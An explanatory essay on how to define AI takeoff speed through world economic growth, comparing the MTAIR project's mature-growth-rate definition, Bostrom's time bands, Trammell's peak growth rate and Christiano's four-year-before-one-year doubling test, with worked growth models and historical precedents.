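# Defining AI takeoff speed by economic growth after high-level machine intelligence matures

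## Background: takeoff, high-level machine intelligence and doubling times

AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI of limited effect to AI far more capable than people, along with the accompanying changes in the world. Researchers disagree about how fast takeoff will be and about what "fast" should refer to. Some measure speed by the time machines will need to get from one level of ability to another, and others by the growth rate of the economy.

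The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tries to map the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its 2021 post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* equates takeoff speed with the growth rate of the world economy, or its closest equivalent, once high-level machine intelligence has matured as a technology. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the larger map, a software model developed from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Users can assign probabilities to the disputed hypotheses. Takeoff speed is one quantity in the model and affects others, such as the chance that a few AI projects pull far ahead of their rivals.

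### High-level machine intelligence

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is the project's term for machines that can, "either individually or collectively", do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or learn to do them quickly by human standards. A large collection of specialised programs would therefore qualify if together they covered nearly all these tasks, even if each program could do only one job. Because the definition covers only information processing, HLMI need not be able to do physical work such as laying bricks, but it would have to be able to plan a building. A system that has never seen a tax return would still count if it could learn to prepare one quickly by human standards.

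This is still a demanding standard. Managers, scientists and company founders process information for a living in a messy physical and social world, so HLMI would need very broad abilities. The tasks it must be able to do include research, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* concludes that HLMI should make it possible to automate the whole process of discovering technological improvements. This is one reason to expect HLMI to affect economic growth.

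The project uses "high-level machine intelligence" instead of the more familiar "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level machine intelligence" or "transformative AI", because people often take those phrases to carry assumptions about intelligence or advanced AI that not everyone accepts. The objection to "general intelligence" is probably that it suggests one versatile mind rather than a crowd of narrow programs, and the objection to "human-level" is probably that it places machines and people on a single scale. "Transformative" seems the worst of the three for this purpose, because it assumes a large effect on the world when a growth-based measure of takeoff is supposed to determine the size of that effect.

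"HLMI" has a second meaning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that expert surveys use the term for machines that outperform humans at every task. That is stricter than the project's "almost all", and the project requires machines only to do the work, not to do it better than people. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for HLMI in the strict sense was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put the machines to work as well as engineers to build them, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues caution that rewording a question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, but an effect of that size would not explain a gap of 69 years. The dates may already be out of date, since prediction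 markets and forecasts from trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s, but the researchers surveyed clearly did not expect capable machines to change the economy as soon as they existed.

### Takeoff by the clock

The word "takeoff" caught on partly because people disliked the term "the singularity". The writer Vernor Vinge had used that term for a technological change so great that nobody before it can understand what comes after. In March 2008 the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton proposed "takeoff" as a replacement in *Better word than "singularity"*. He thought "singularity" confused mathematicians, who already use it for something else, and told everyone else nothing. "Takeoff" suggested a sudden acceleration and leaving the ground for a new realm. Templeton did not claim to have coined the word, and he pointed out that students of the subject already spoke regularly of a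 "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff".

Those older terms were loosely defined. The *ai takeoff* entry on the discussion site LessWrong's wiki describes a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local increase in capability over minutes, days or months, outside human control. Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec both preferred a soft takeoff because they thought it would be safer and easier to engineer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea more exact in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He started the clock when a machine roughly matches human intelligence and stopped it at strong superintelligence, by which he meant an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. He then sorted takeoffs by the time in between, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a short study by a group that researches the future of AI, sets out the three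 bands:

- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

A takeoff of a few weeks does not clearly fit any of Bostrom's bands. He chose them with human reactions in mind. Governments can respond to a takeoff that lasts decades, and engineers can test each system before building a stronger one. If takeoff lasts only hours, hardly anyone can do anything they had not prepared beforehand. Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff, though he did not exclude a slow one. He argued that the rate of improvement equals the effort going into the problem divided by the difficulty of making progress, and that effort would climb steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it.

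Bostrom's definition seems to match common usage, as AI Impacts note. Elapsed time is an easy measure to understand, but it is hard to tell when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts also point out that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous. A machine might surpass people at one kind of work years before it matches them at another, which would leave "human-level" intelligence without a clear date. Strong superintelligence is even harder to recognise. An economic measure replaces both thresholds with a quantity that statisticians already publish, but it measures something rather different. Bostrom's definition doesn't refer to output, and a takeoff of a given length could in principle lead to almost any rate of growth.

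### World output and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what its economy produces in a year. GWP can rise in money terms because the world produces more or because prices rise. Real growth excludes the price rises. For example, if GWP rose by 7.9% in money terms in a year when prices rose by 4.7%, real growth was about 3.1%, because 1.079 divided by 1.047 is about 1.031. GWP growth means real growth unless otherwise specified.

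An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year multiplies its output by (1 + *g*) every year, and by (1 + *g*)^*t* over *t* years. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the time that output takes to double:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is a fraction, so 3% is 0.03.

| Real growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 25 years, starting from 1 |
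|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 2.1 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 76 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 706 |
| 100% | 1 year | 34 million |

The 18.9% figure comes from solving the doubling-time formula for the growth rate. Output that doubles every *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which is 0.189 for *T* = 4. A popular shortcut estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate in per cent. It works well at 3%, but at 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of 1, so it is best avoided for the rates that come up in this subject.

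Doubling times are easier to grasp than percentages when growth is very fast or very slow. Some of the forecasts that *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises have the economy doubling in weeks or months. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, which is growth of 409,500%. For the distant past, the percentages are very small. Using historical estimates that are sparse for early periods, AI Impacts find that GWP doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, which is average growth of about 0.07% a year.

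The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the standard source for current world growth. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the IMF forecast world output growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. The Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026) reports a projection of 3.4% for 2027. At 3.1% the world economy doubles in a little under 23 years, and at 3.5% in about 20. So the baseline for any claim about takeoff is growth of a little over 3% a year, which doubles the economy every two decades or so.

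National growth rates vary widely around that figure. ABC News gives 2.3% for the United States in 2026, which means output doubles in about 30 years, and 1.1% for the euro area, which means 63 years. India, the fastest-growing major economy, is at 7%, or about ten years. Because of this spread, the world total depends on how much weight each country gets. The main forecast in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) weights countries by purchasing power, which gives poorer countries, many of them fast-growing, a larger share than they get in a separate table that uses market exchange rates. The choice usually moves the world figure by less than a percentage point, which makes almost no difference to the question of whether output will one day double every year.

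AI already accounts for some of the 3.1%. The IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices. The baseline would presumably be a little lower without the boom.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. With *Y* for output, *Y*₀ for output at the start, *t* for time and *r* for the continuous growth rate, which equals ln(1 + *g*):

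d*Y*/d*t* = *rY*, so *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ · e^(*rt*)

An economy growing at a constant rate *r* has a constant doubling time of ln 2 / *r*. At 3%, it takes 23 years to go from 1 to 2 and another 23 to go from 2 to 4. Steady growth of 3% or even 0.07% is exponential, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "explosive".

Under hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the level of output, so that each doubling is shorter than the last:

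d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*) with *a*, *b* > 0, so *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)^(1/*b*)

The constant *a* sets the overall pace of growth, and *b* sets the strength of the feedback from output to growth. Each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time halves with each doubling when *b* = 1, and the equation becomes the exponential one when *b* = 0. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, *T* = 1/(*abY*₀^*b*), whereas exponential growth is unbounded but remains finite at every date.

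Andreas Ehn, commenting on Templeton's post, gave an example that needs no calculus. Suppose that computer speed per dollar doubles every two years, and that machines as intelligent as people take over designing computers. The machines need two years for the first doubling. They then run on the new computers, think twice as fast, and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. This growth follows the hyperbolic equation with *b* = 1.

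As an illustration, if world output followed the same pattern and its first doubling took 23 years, about as long as it would today, the next doublings would take 11.5 years, just under 6, and just under 3. The first doubling to take less than a year would begin more than 44 years in, and the whole infinite series would be over by year 46. An exponential economy with the same first doubling would have doubled twice by then. For most of the first 23 years, an observer with ordinary, noisy statistics might find it hard to tell which of the two economies they were living in.

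No real economy can produce infinite output. Ehn himself called the absence of physical limits "a big assumption", and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also treats hyperbolic growth as occurring before the economy reaches such limits. A forecast of hyperbolic growth therefore predicts only that doubling times will keep getting shorter until growth meets some limit.

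## Growth after the technology matures: what the definition says

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines takeoff speed by the mature growth rate, which is the growth rate of world economic output after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has matured as a technology and before physical limits slow growth. If the idea of a world economy no longer makes sense once HLMI exists, the definition applies to "the next closest thing".

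The project treats economic growth after HLMI matures as a separate question from how suddenly AI improves. Someone could believe HLMI will arrive overnight and still expect a slow takeoff in this sense if they think the economy will grow at 5% a year afterwards.

The definition allows for "the next closest thing" to GDP because GDP might stop making sense in a world where machines do nearly all the work. The project says that its discussion doesn't depend on questions of GDP measurement, but it doesn't name a substitute, and different substitutes can give different answers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* simulates a United States economy in which robots and AI have replaced all human workers but still use today's production techniques. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while energy output takes between 2.4 and 4.3 years to double, depending on the scenario. Growth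 would therefore look much faster if measured by machinery output than by energy output. This gap would narrow later, because the industries that matter for growth settle towards a common rate, so the choice of substitute may matter less for the mature growth rate than for growth in the first few years.

### Neither the first faster doubling nor the last

The economy will probably go through several doublings of different lengths after HLMI, and "the new doubling time" could refer to any of them. The project uses the doubling time after HLMI has matured and before the economy reaches physical limits such as the speed of light. "Perhaps it is the fastest doubling time we ever attain," the project suggests. It rules out the first doubling that is faster than today's, because if growth is accelerating then even faster doublings will follow. It also rules out the final doubling time, because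 physical limits must eventually make doublings very long in every scenario, so the final one can't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose output starts at 1 and then doubles eight times:

| Doubling | Length in years | Ends in year | Output at the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 4 | 5.9% |
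| 3 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 18.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 41 | 16 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 32 | 300% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 42 | 64 | 300% |
| 7 | 3 | 45 | 128 | 26% |
| 8 | 30 | 75 | 256 | 2.3% |

The first faster doubling takes 12 years, which suggests a mild speed-up. The last takes 30 years, which would suggest that AI had slowed the economy. The fastest takes half a year, so output quadruples in a year. Half a year is the project's figure if the suggestion it qualifies with "perhaps" is right, but growth is that fast for only one of the 75 years.

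*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* gives a good reason not to measure takeoff speed by the first faster doubling. An economy can't grow at its new rate on the day the technology arrives, because it has the wrong mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods for rapid growth and too few machines and raw metals. In one version of the simulation, half of output goes into investment, equipment runs around the clock, and new capital takes half a year to build. Energy output then takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

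A simpler calculation in the same work assumes that investors put a share of GDP into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it produces. If they put in 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases because it depends on what the technology can do, while the time to the first doubling depends partly on how much people invest at the start. The project's choice to look beyond the first doubling therefore seems right if the aim is to learn about the technology.

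### From intelligence to a growth rate

The project estimates the mature growth rate in two steps, and the first is about AI itself. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that capabilities rise almost vertically over a large range. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* predicts such an explosion through better software if people develop HLMI and three conditions hold:

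- Further gains in intelligence do not become "strongly" harder as AI improves, which means exponentially harder or worse.
- There is no upper limit to intelligence, or to what intelligence can achieve, just above the human level.
- Progress depends mainly on how intelligent the researchers are, and not on something like physical experiments that nobody can speed up.

An explosion could also come through hardware. HLMIs researching computer chips would make more and better chips, which would run more HLMIs to do more research. This could happen even if no individual AI became cleverer. The explosion need not start as soon as HLMI exists, since the economy could go through some slower doublings first.

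In the second step, the project assumes that if there is an intelligence explosion, economic growth becomes roughly hyperbolic too.

If there is no explosion, the project assumes that the economy switches to a new, faster exponential rate. It estimates a speed-up factor, the new growth rate divided by the current one. Dividing today's doubling time of about 23 years by this factor gives the new doubling time, so a factor of 100 would mean output doubles about every twelve weeks. The starting estimate comes from how much growth sped up at the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The project then raises it if gains in intelligence are easy around the level of HLMI, do not become much harder beyond it and have no nearby upper limit. It lowers the estimate if these conditions fail.

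Among worlds without an intelligence explosion, this adjustment gives the highest growth estimates to those where slow physical processes hold back AI research. By the project's own reasoning, such processes must be the obstacle if there is no explosion even though gains in intelligence don't become strongly harder and have no nearby limit. This result is strange because the same processes would probably slow the rest of the economy too, but the project doesn't list them among the direct inputs to its growth estimate. It does say that the question of physical bottlenecks (inputs that stay scarce and so limit progress however fast everything else improves) needs more detail in a future version.

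The project planned to give the new exponential rate as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the growth rate follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that could be ten times larger or smaller than the best guess, and the project considers itself at least that uncertain. For example, if the median doubling time is one month and a standard deviation is a factor of ten, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true doubling time is between three days and ten months. In this example, a few extremely fast cases pull the mean growth rate up to about 14 times the median, so it matters a great deal which one a forecaster quotes. A lognormal growth rate can't be zero or negative, so this distribution leaves out permanent stagnation and collapse.

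*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, a later post in the same series, calls the growth estimate the "Final Speedup Factor". A higher value makes it more likely both that one AI project will overpower the rest and that society will come to depend on AI.

### Intelligence, capability and economic effect

These steps only work if more intelligent AI is also more capable and more economically useful. The project uses "intelligence" and "capability" interchangeably, and assumes that AI's practical effect on the economy grows roughly in line with both. It describes this as a doubtful simplification, and cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who says that general intelligence and capability are probably not the same thing.

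In one of the project's examples, engineers use ten times as much computing power for a future language model, and its accuracy on a language test rises from 99% to 99.9%. By the test's standards, this tenfold drop in errors is steady progress. But the smaller model might plan only a day ahead and do little more than write news articles, while the larger one might plan a year ahead and run companies and governments. Their economic value would then differ enormously. Most of the evidence about how AI improves with more computing power comes from tests like this one. Direct evidence about economic usefulness may not be available until HLMI is much closer, according to the project.

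AI can also progress rapidly with little effect on growth. According to the project, slow politics, regulation and cost disease could lengthen the new doubling times, or even cause periods of stagnation, while AI continues to accelerate. Cost disease is the tendency of services that are hard to automate to become relatively more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere. If people spend most of their income on such services, cheap and plentiful output from other industries adds little to total growth.

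I think these doubts are more serious for the hyperbolic case than for the exponential one.

If there is no intelligence explosion, the project bases its starting estimate on history and uses assumptions about intelligence only to adjust it up or down. For the case with an explosion, it simply assumes that hyperbolic growth in capabilities leads to hyperbolic growth in output. The best defence of this assumption is that HLMI can by definition do almost all information-processing work, including research, so little work of that kind would be left to hold growth back. But the definition doesn't cover physical work, which could still be a bottleneck.

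### When is HLMI mature?

The 2021 definition has no criterion for "mature". *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* shows what one could look like, measuring takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. People may disagree about whether a system has reached 20%, but they would be applying the same threshold.

The word "could" matters there because a business may take years to adopt a system that already works. The same work distinguishes capability takeoff (how fast AI's abilities improve) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). Decisions about deployment affect impact takeoff much more than capability takeoff. "Mature" could mean either that a technology works well or that it is used everywhere.

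In the invented example, suppose that the first HLMI appears in year 36, that nearly all businesses are using it by year 41, and that it stops improving in year 42. The next doubling after maturity takes four years if HLMI is mature as soon as it exists, half a year if it is mature once it is in general use, and three years if it is mature once it stops improving. In the last case, physical limits may already be causing some of the slowdown. All three are ordinary uses of the word "mature", and they give growth rates from 18.9% to 300% a year.

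The last of these meanings causes a further problem if there is an intelligence explosion, because AI would then keep improving until it approached some fundamental limit. If the same limit stops economic growth, HLMI matures just as growth slows, and there is no period between the two in which to measure growth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* suggests a more exact meaning of "mature", although it does not use the word in quite this way. In its simulation, economic growth approaches a maximum rate as the mix of industries adjusts, so one could call the technology mature once growth has settled near that rate. This definition works because the simulation holds technology fixed. It would be much harder to apply to an economy in which HLMI keeps inventing better machines, since the maximum rate would keep rising.

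### Hyperbolic growth has no single rate

Even an agreed date for maturity would not be enough if growth is hyperbolic. Differentiating the logarithm of the hyperbolic formula for output gives the growth rate at time *t*:

growth rate = 1 / (*b*(*T* − *t*))

As before, *b* is the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth rate depends only on *b* and the time left until *T*. With *b* = 1, the continuous growth rate is 10% a year when ten years are left, 100% when one year is left and 1,200% when one month is left. The economy never settles into a steady rate, so there is no reason to choose one of these figures over the others as "the" growth rate. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run economic growth, describes any system whose growth rate rises with its size as "inherently unstable".

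Something must eventually stop the acceleration, and the fastest growth rate depends on what that is. With *b* = 1, each doubling takes half the time left until *T*, so a doubling that takes a year starts two years before *T*, and one that takes a day starts two days before. Two forecasters could agree about everything except the physical limits, with one expecting growth to stop accelerating when output doubles every year and the other when it doubles every day. Their forecasts would be identical until about two years before *T*, but the takeoff speeds they predict would differ by a factor of 365.

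The project avoids this problem by describing the growth as "roughly hyperbolic" instead of giving a number. Its table of well-known positions on takeoff gives doubling times for some people and a hyperbolic pattern for others. This is reasonable when nobody knows where the limits are, but takeoff speed is then sometimes a rate and sometimes the shape of a curve, which makes it hard to say how much faster one takeoff is than another.

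### Using the peak growth rate instead

A footnote in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), by the Epoch AI researcher Philip Trammell, offers a possible fix for the 2021 definition, though Trammell didn't intend it as one. He forecasts the "peak" growth rate of real GDP, and defines the peak as a rate "sustained over at least one 'OOM of growth'". OOM stands for order of magnitude, so output has to rise at least tenfold. This wording helps with both problems in the 2021 definition.

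The peak growth rate can be identified without deciding when HLMI matured. It exists even if growth accelerates, as long as the acceleration eventually stops, and Trammell gives a reason to think it would. In a simple economy where robots make everything, including more robots, the growth rate is the share of output that goes into new robots multiplied by the number of robots each robot can build in a year. Better technology raises the number each robot can build until robots reproduce as fast as is physically feasible. Growth then stays at that maximum rate for as long as resources allow.

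The tenfold requirement excludes brief spikes. If a war halves an economy's output, rebuilding might double it within a few years without any new technology. A definition based on the fastest doubling ever could include such a recovery, but one that requires a tenfold rise almost certainly would not.

"Sustained" still needs a more exact meaning. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, and the three fastest doublings in the invented example multiply output by only eight. If "sustained" refers to the average, the fastest tenfold rise runs from 8 in year 40 to 80 just before year 43, which is growth of about 117% a year, or a doubling time of nearly eleven months. If growth must never fall below the stated rate during the tenfold rise, the slower seventh doubling limits the peak to only 26% a year. The fastest single doubling gave 300%. These differences are large for a short burst, but they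 would mostly disappear if fast growth lasted for many doublings, as it would in Trammell's robot economy if resources held out.

The peak can also be identified only afterwards. In year 41 of the example, output has just doubled in a single year, but the fastest tenfold rise until then took almost 25 years, an average of just under 10% a year. A statistician using Trammell's wording would therefore see hardly any sign of how fast the economy was now growing.

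## Measuring the transition instead: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Nobody could work out the invented economy's peak growth rate until about year 43, when growth was already slowing. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that gives a result earlier. It counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The invented economy doubles between years 36 and 40 and again between years 40 and 41, so statisticians would know by year 41 that its takeoff was slow, whatever growth did afterwards.

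AI Impacts require the four-year doubling to be complete before the one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, almost any path would pass, because four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. To pass, the economy must have grown by an average of at least 18.9% a year for four years before the first year of 100% growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate that followed, describes this as an intermediate phase between today's growth and a "truly crazy" one.

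A takeoff is fast if it fails this test. Taken literally, this would include an economy that grows at 3% a year forever, since it never has a four-year doubling. In a 2020 survey of definitions of takeoff, Matthew Barnett dealt with this by adding a third case, "no takeoff", for people who think output will never double in a year. He suggested that growth in such a world might never exceed 30% or so a year. An economy that settled at 50% a year would still be hard to classify, because it would have four-year doublings but never a one-year doubling.

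The test was nevertheless exact enough for the forecasting site Metaculus to adopt it about a month later, in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In April 2025, forecasters there put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57%.

### Why a four-year doubling might come first

Christiano expects merely very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might raise growth to, say, 50% a year but not to 100%, and he thinks the gap between the two kinds of AI would probably last years rather than months or decades. Two years at 50% would double output and pass the test. Weaker AI would then have already transformed the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived.

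He argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of very advanced AI would have almost as large an effect. He thinks this pattern has held up well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding proponent of fast takeoff, responded to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a debate between them. He agreed that weaker versions would exist but not that they would have comparable effects. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but at that point it was of little use as a source of power. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain, yet they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

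Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies constantly try to make their systems useful, so he argued that they are less likely to miss such a large improvement. Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either, yet a small set of changes let people master thousands of new subjects. AI developers could come across something similar.

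An Astral Codex Ten post uses the chimpanzee comparison to estimate roughly how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably couldn't double world output, so a takeoff on this timetable would fail the test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. The post calls the comparison forced, and nothing obvious links the pace of evolution to the pace of engineering.

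Christiano seems right that the chimpanzee case is weak evidence about a technology that people are deliberately trying to make useful. Yudkowsky's reactor example is harder to dismiss, because engineers were trying to make the reactor work. Much depends on whether AI must cross a threshold before it becomes valuable, like the language model that could run a company only once its error rate was low enough. Two people could therefore agree about AI's technical progress and still disagree about whether the economy would have a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling.

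They could also disagree about whether "slow" is the right word. Christiano points out that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, since weaker systems already matter. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the word because a gradual takeoff could take less calendar time than a sudden one. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from the present. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, so the two claims conflict less than they seem to.

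### The path and the destination

Christiano's test measures how growth speeds up on the way to its mature rate. Neither the path nor the mature rate determines the other. The table shows four economies that all start at 3% growth and eventually double within a year. There is no agreed boundary between fast and slow mature growth rates, so "slow" in the table means the lower of two rates.

| | Settles at one doubling every 11 months | Settles at one doubling every week |
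|---|---|---|
| Growth climbs gradually over 15 years | Slow by both measures | Slow by Christiano's test, fast by the mature growth rate |
| Growth jumps within a few months | Fast by Christiano's test, slow by the mature growth rate | Fast by both measures |

The economy in the top right has years of obviously abnormal growth before its first one-year doubling, and eventually multiplies its output by about 4.5 quadrillion a year (if resources allow). The one in the bottom left changes almost without warning and then grows far more slowly. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* recognises this difference and notes that a slow takeoff of the kind Christiano predicts would still have hyperbolic growth. Its doubling times would keep shrinking after the first one-year doubling, when the test ends.

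The test cannot distinguish slow from fast takeoff if growth stays low. Growth of 5% a year after HLMI would count as a slow takeoff by the mature growth rate but as no takeoff by Barnett's classification.

The pace of the transition matters more for estimating how much economic warning governments will get. Growth after high-level machine intelligence matures is more relevant to questions about the world afterwards, such as how quickly a small lead in technology would turn into a large one.

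### Adding AI output to human output

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could progress gradually and still fail the test. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, even its very rapid growth hardly changes total output until AI is about to take over.

In a reply, Christiano offered a simple model. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output be *a*, which multiplies by *k* every year. The first one-year doubling begins when

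1 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1 / (*k* − 2)

If AI output quadruples every year (*k* = 4), the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. With human output fixed at 1, total output is then 1.5, and a year later it is 3. The table compares this with an economy in which AI output multiplies by 2.5 a year. Year 4 is the start of the first one-year doubling in both.

| Year | AI output, *k* = 4 | Total output, *k* = 4 | AI output, *k* = 2.5 | Total output, *k* = 2.5 |
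|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.051 | 1.051 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 | 0.128 | 1.128 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 1.031 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

With *k* = 4, output rises by only 50% between years 0 and 4. It grows even less over earlier four-year intervals, so no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, and takeoff is fast. With *k* = 2.5, output nearly triples over the same four years, so takeoff is slow. AI output grows at a constant exponential rate in both economies.

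The boundary follows from comparing output when the one-year doubling begins, 1 + *a*, with output four years earlier, 1 + *a*/*k*⁴. Output has at least doubled in between if

*k*⁴(3 − *k*) ≥ 2

For *k* above 2, this holds up to about 2.97. At 3, AI output grows from 1/81 of human output to equal it in four years, and total output multiplies by 1.98, just short of doubling. Christiano treats a tripling each year as the boundary because human output would be growing a little too. If human output grew at 3% a year, the boundary would be about 3.2.

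If AI output at most doubles each year and human output stays flat, total output never doubles in a year, because it always grows more slowly than AI output. This economy belongs to Barnett's third case, even though machines eventually produce nearly everything in it.

Christiano also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on for other lengths. In the model with *k* = 2.5, the first two-year doubling begins when AI output is about 24% of human output, and total output has grown by only about 24% over the previous eight years. This economy therefore fails the test with eight and two years, although it passes with four years and one. No growth rate in this model passes both versions. To pass with eight and two, AI output would have to grow by less than about 73% a year, and at that pace total output never doubles within a single year. The choice of periods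 therefore affects the result, at least when AI starts from almost nothing.

The real economy would be more complicated. Christiano expects several things to slow takeoff compared with the model:

- People and AI probably complement each other to some extent, so that together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI then adds noticeably to output earlier.
- AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as researchers, so doubling the supply of researchers would not double its results.
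- Rapidly rising investment has driven some of AI's growth, and companies may find it hard to keep raising investment at the same pace once they are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

Takeoff may also be faster than the model implies, for two reasons. First, only a small minority of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. AI could then speed up its own development when its output matched that of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. Second, the economic value of additional AI systems could rise as they improved, which would increase *k* over time.

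Christiano thinks takeoff could count as fast or slow depending on which reasonable method is used to value AI research relative to other intellectual work. One method he suggests is to use the value that "alien accountants" would assign after working out what the research was worth in the long run. They might record an enormous rise in output years before it showed up in ordinary sales figures. Takeoff would then look slower by the doubling test, because growth would start to speed up earlier.

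He suspects that the most important question is how much revenue very general AI earns before it transforms the economy. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how investors valued AI's future.

### Smooth growth that fails the test

The model of added AI output has two parts that grow at different rates, but hyperbolic growth, which describes the whole economy with a single equation, can also fail the test. With feedback of strength *b*, each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before, so the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes 2^*b* years. The economy passes only if that is four years or less, so *b* can be at most 2, which means each doubling must take at least a quarter as long as the one before.

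With *b* = 1, successive doublings might take four years, two years, one year and six months. Output doubles over four years well before it first doubles in one, so takeoff is slow. With *b* = 3, successive doublings might take 64 years, eight years, one year and six and a half weeks. Output rises by only about 65% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. Growth accelerates smoothly even in this case, and an observer who knew the equation could have predicted the whole path from the beginning.

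A growth path with sudden jumps can count as slow takeoff under this test. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% to 20%, stays there for four years, and then jumps overnight to 100%. Output rises by 107% in the four years at 20%, so it doubles before the one-year doubling starts. The test measures whether growth spends long enough at an intermediate level, so "smooth" would be a misleading name for what it measures, just as "slow" is.

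Hyperbolic growth at least avoids the problem with different lengths of time. Because the ratio between successive doubling times is constant, the economy gets the same result on the test whether the doubling times used are four years and one year, eight and two, or any other pair in the same proportion.

### Has output ever sped up that quickly?

AI Impacts also applied Christiano's factor of four to the past, when doublings took centuries or longer. It looked for times when gross world product doubled in some number of years, *n*, without having previously doubled in 4*n* years or less. Any such case would be a precedent for a fast takeoff, though on a much longer timescale.

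They used the estimates on Wikipedia, most of which come from the economic historian Bradford DeLong's 1998 series. For each date, they checked how long output had taken to double and whether a doubling in at most four times as long had finished before that one started. They found two apparent cases:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
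- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. This period includes the beginning of agriculture, in around 9000 BC.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. Growth sped up enormously, but by these estimates it did so gradually enough to pass.

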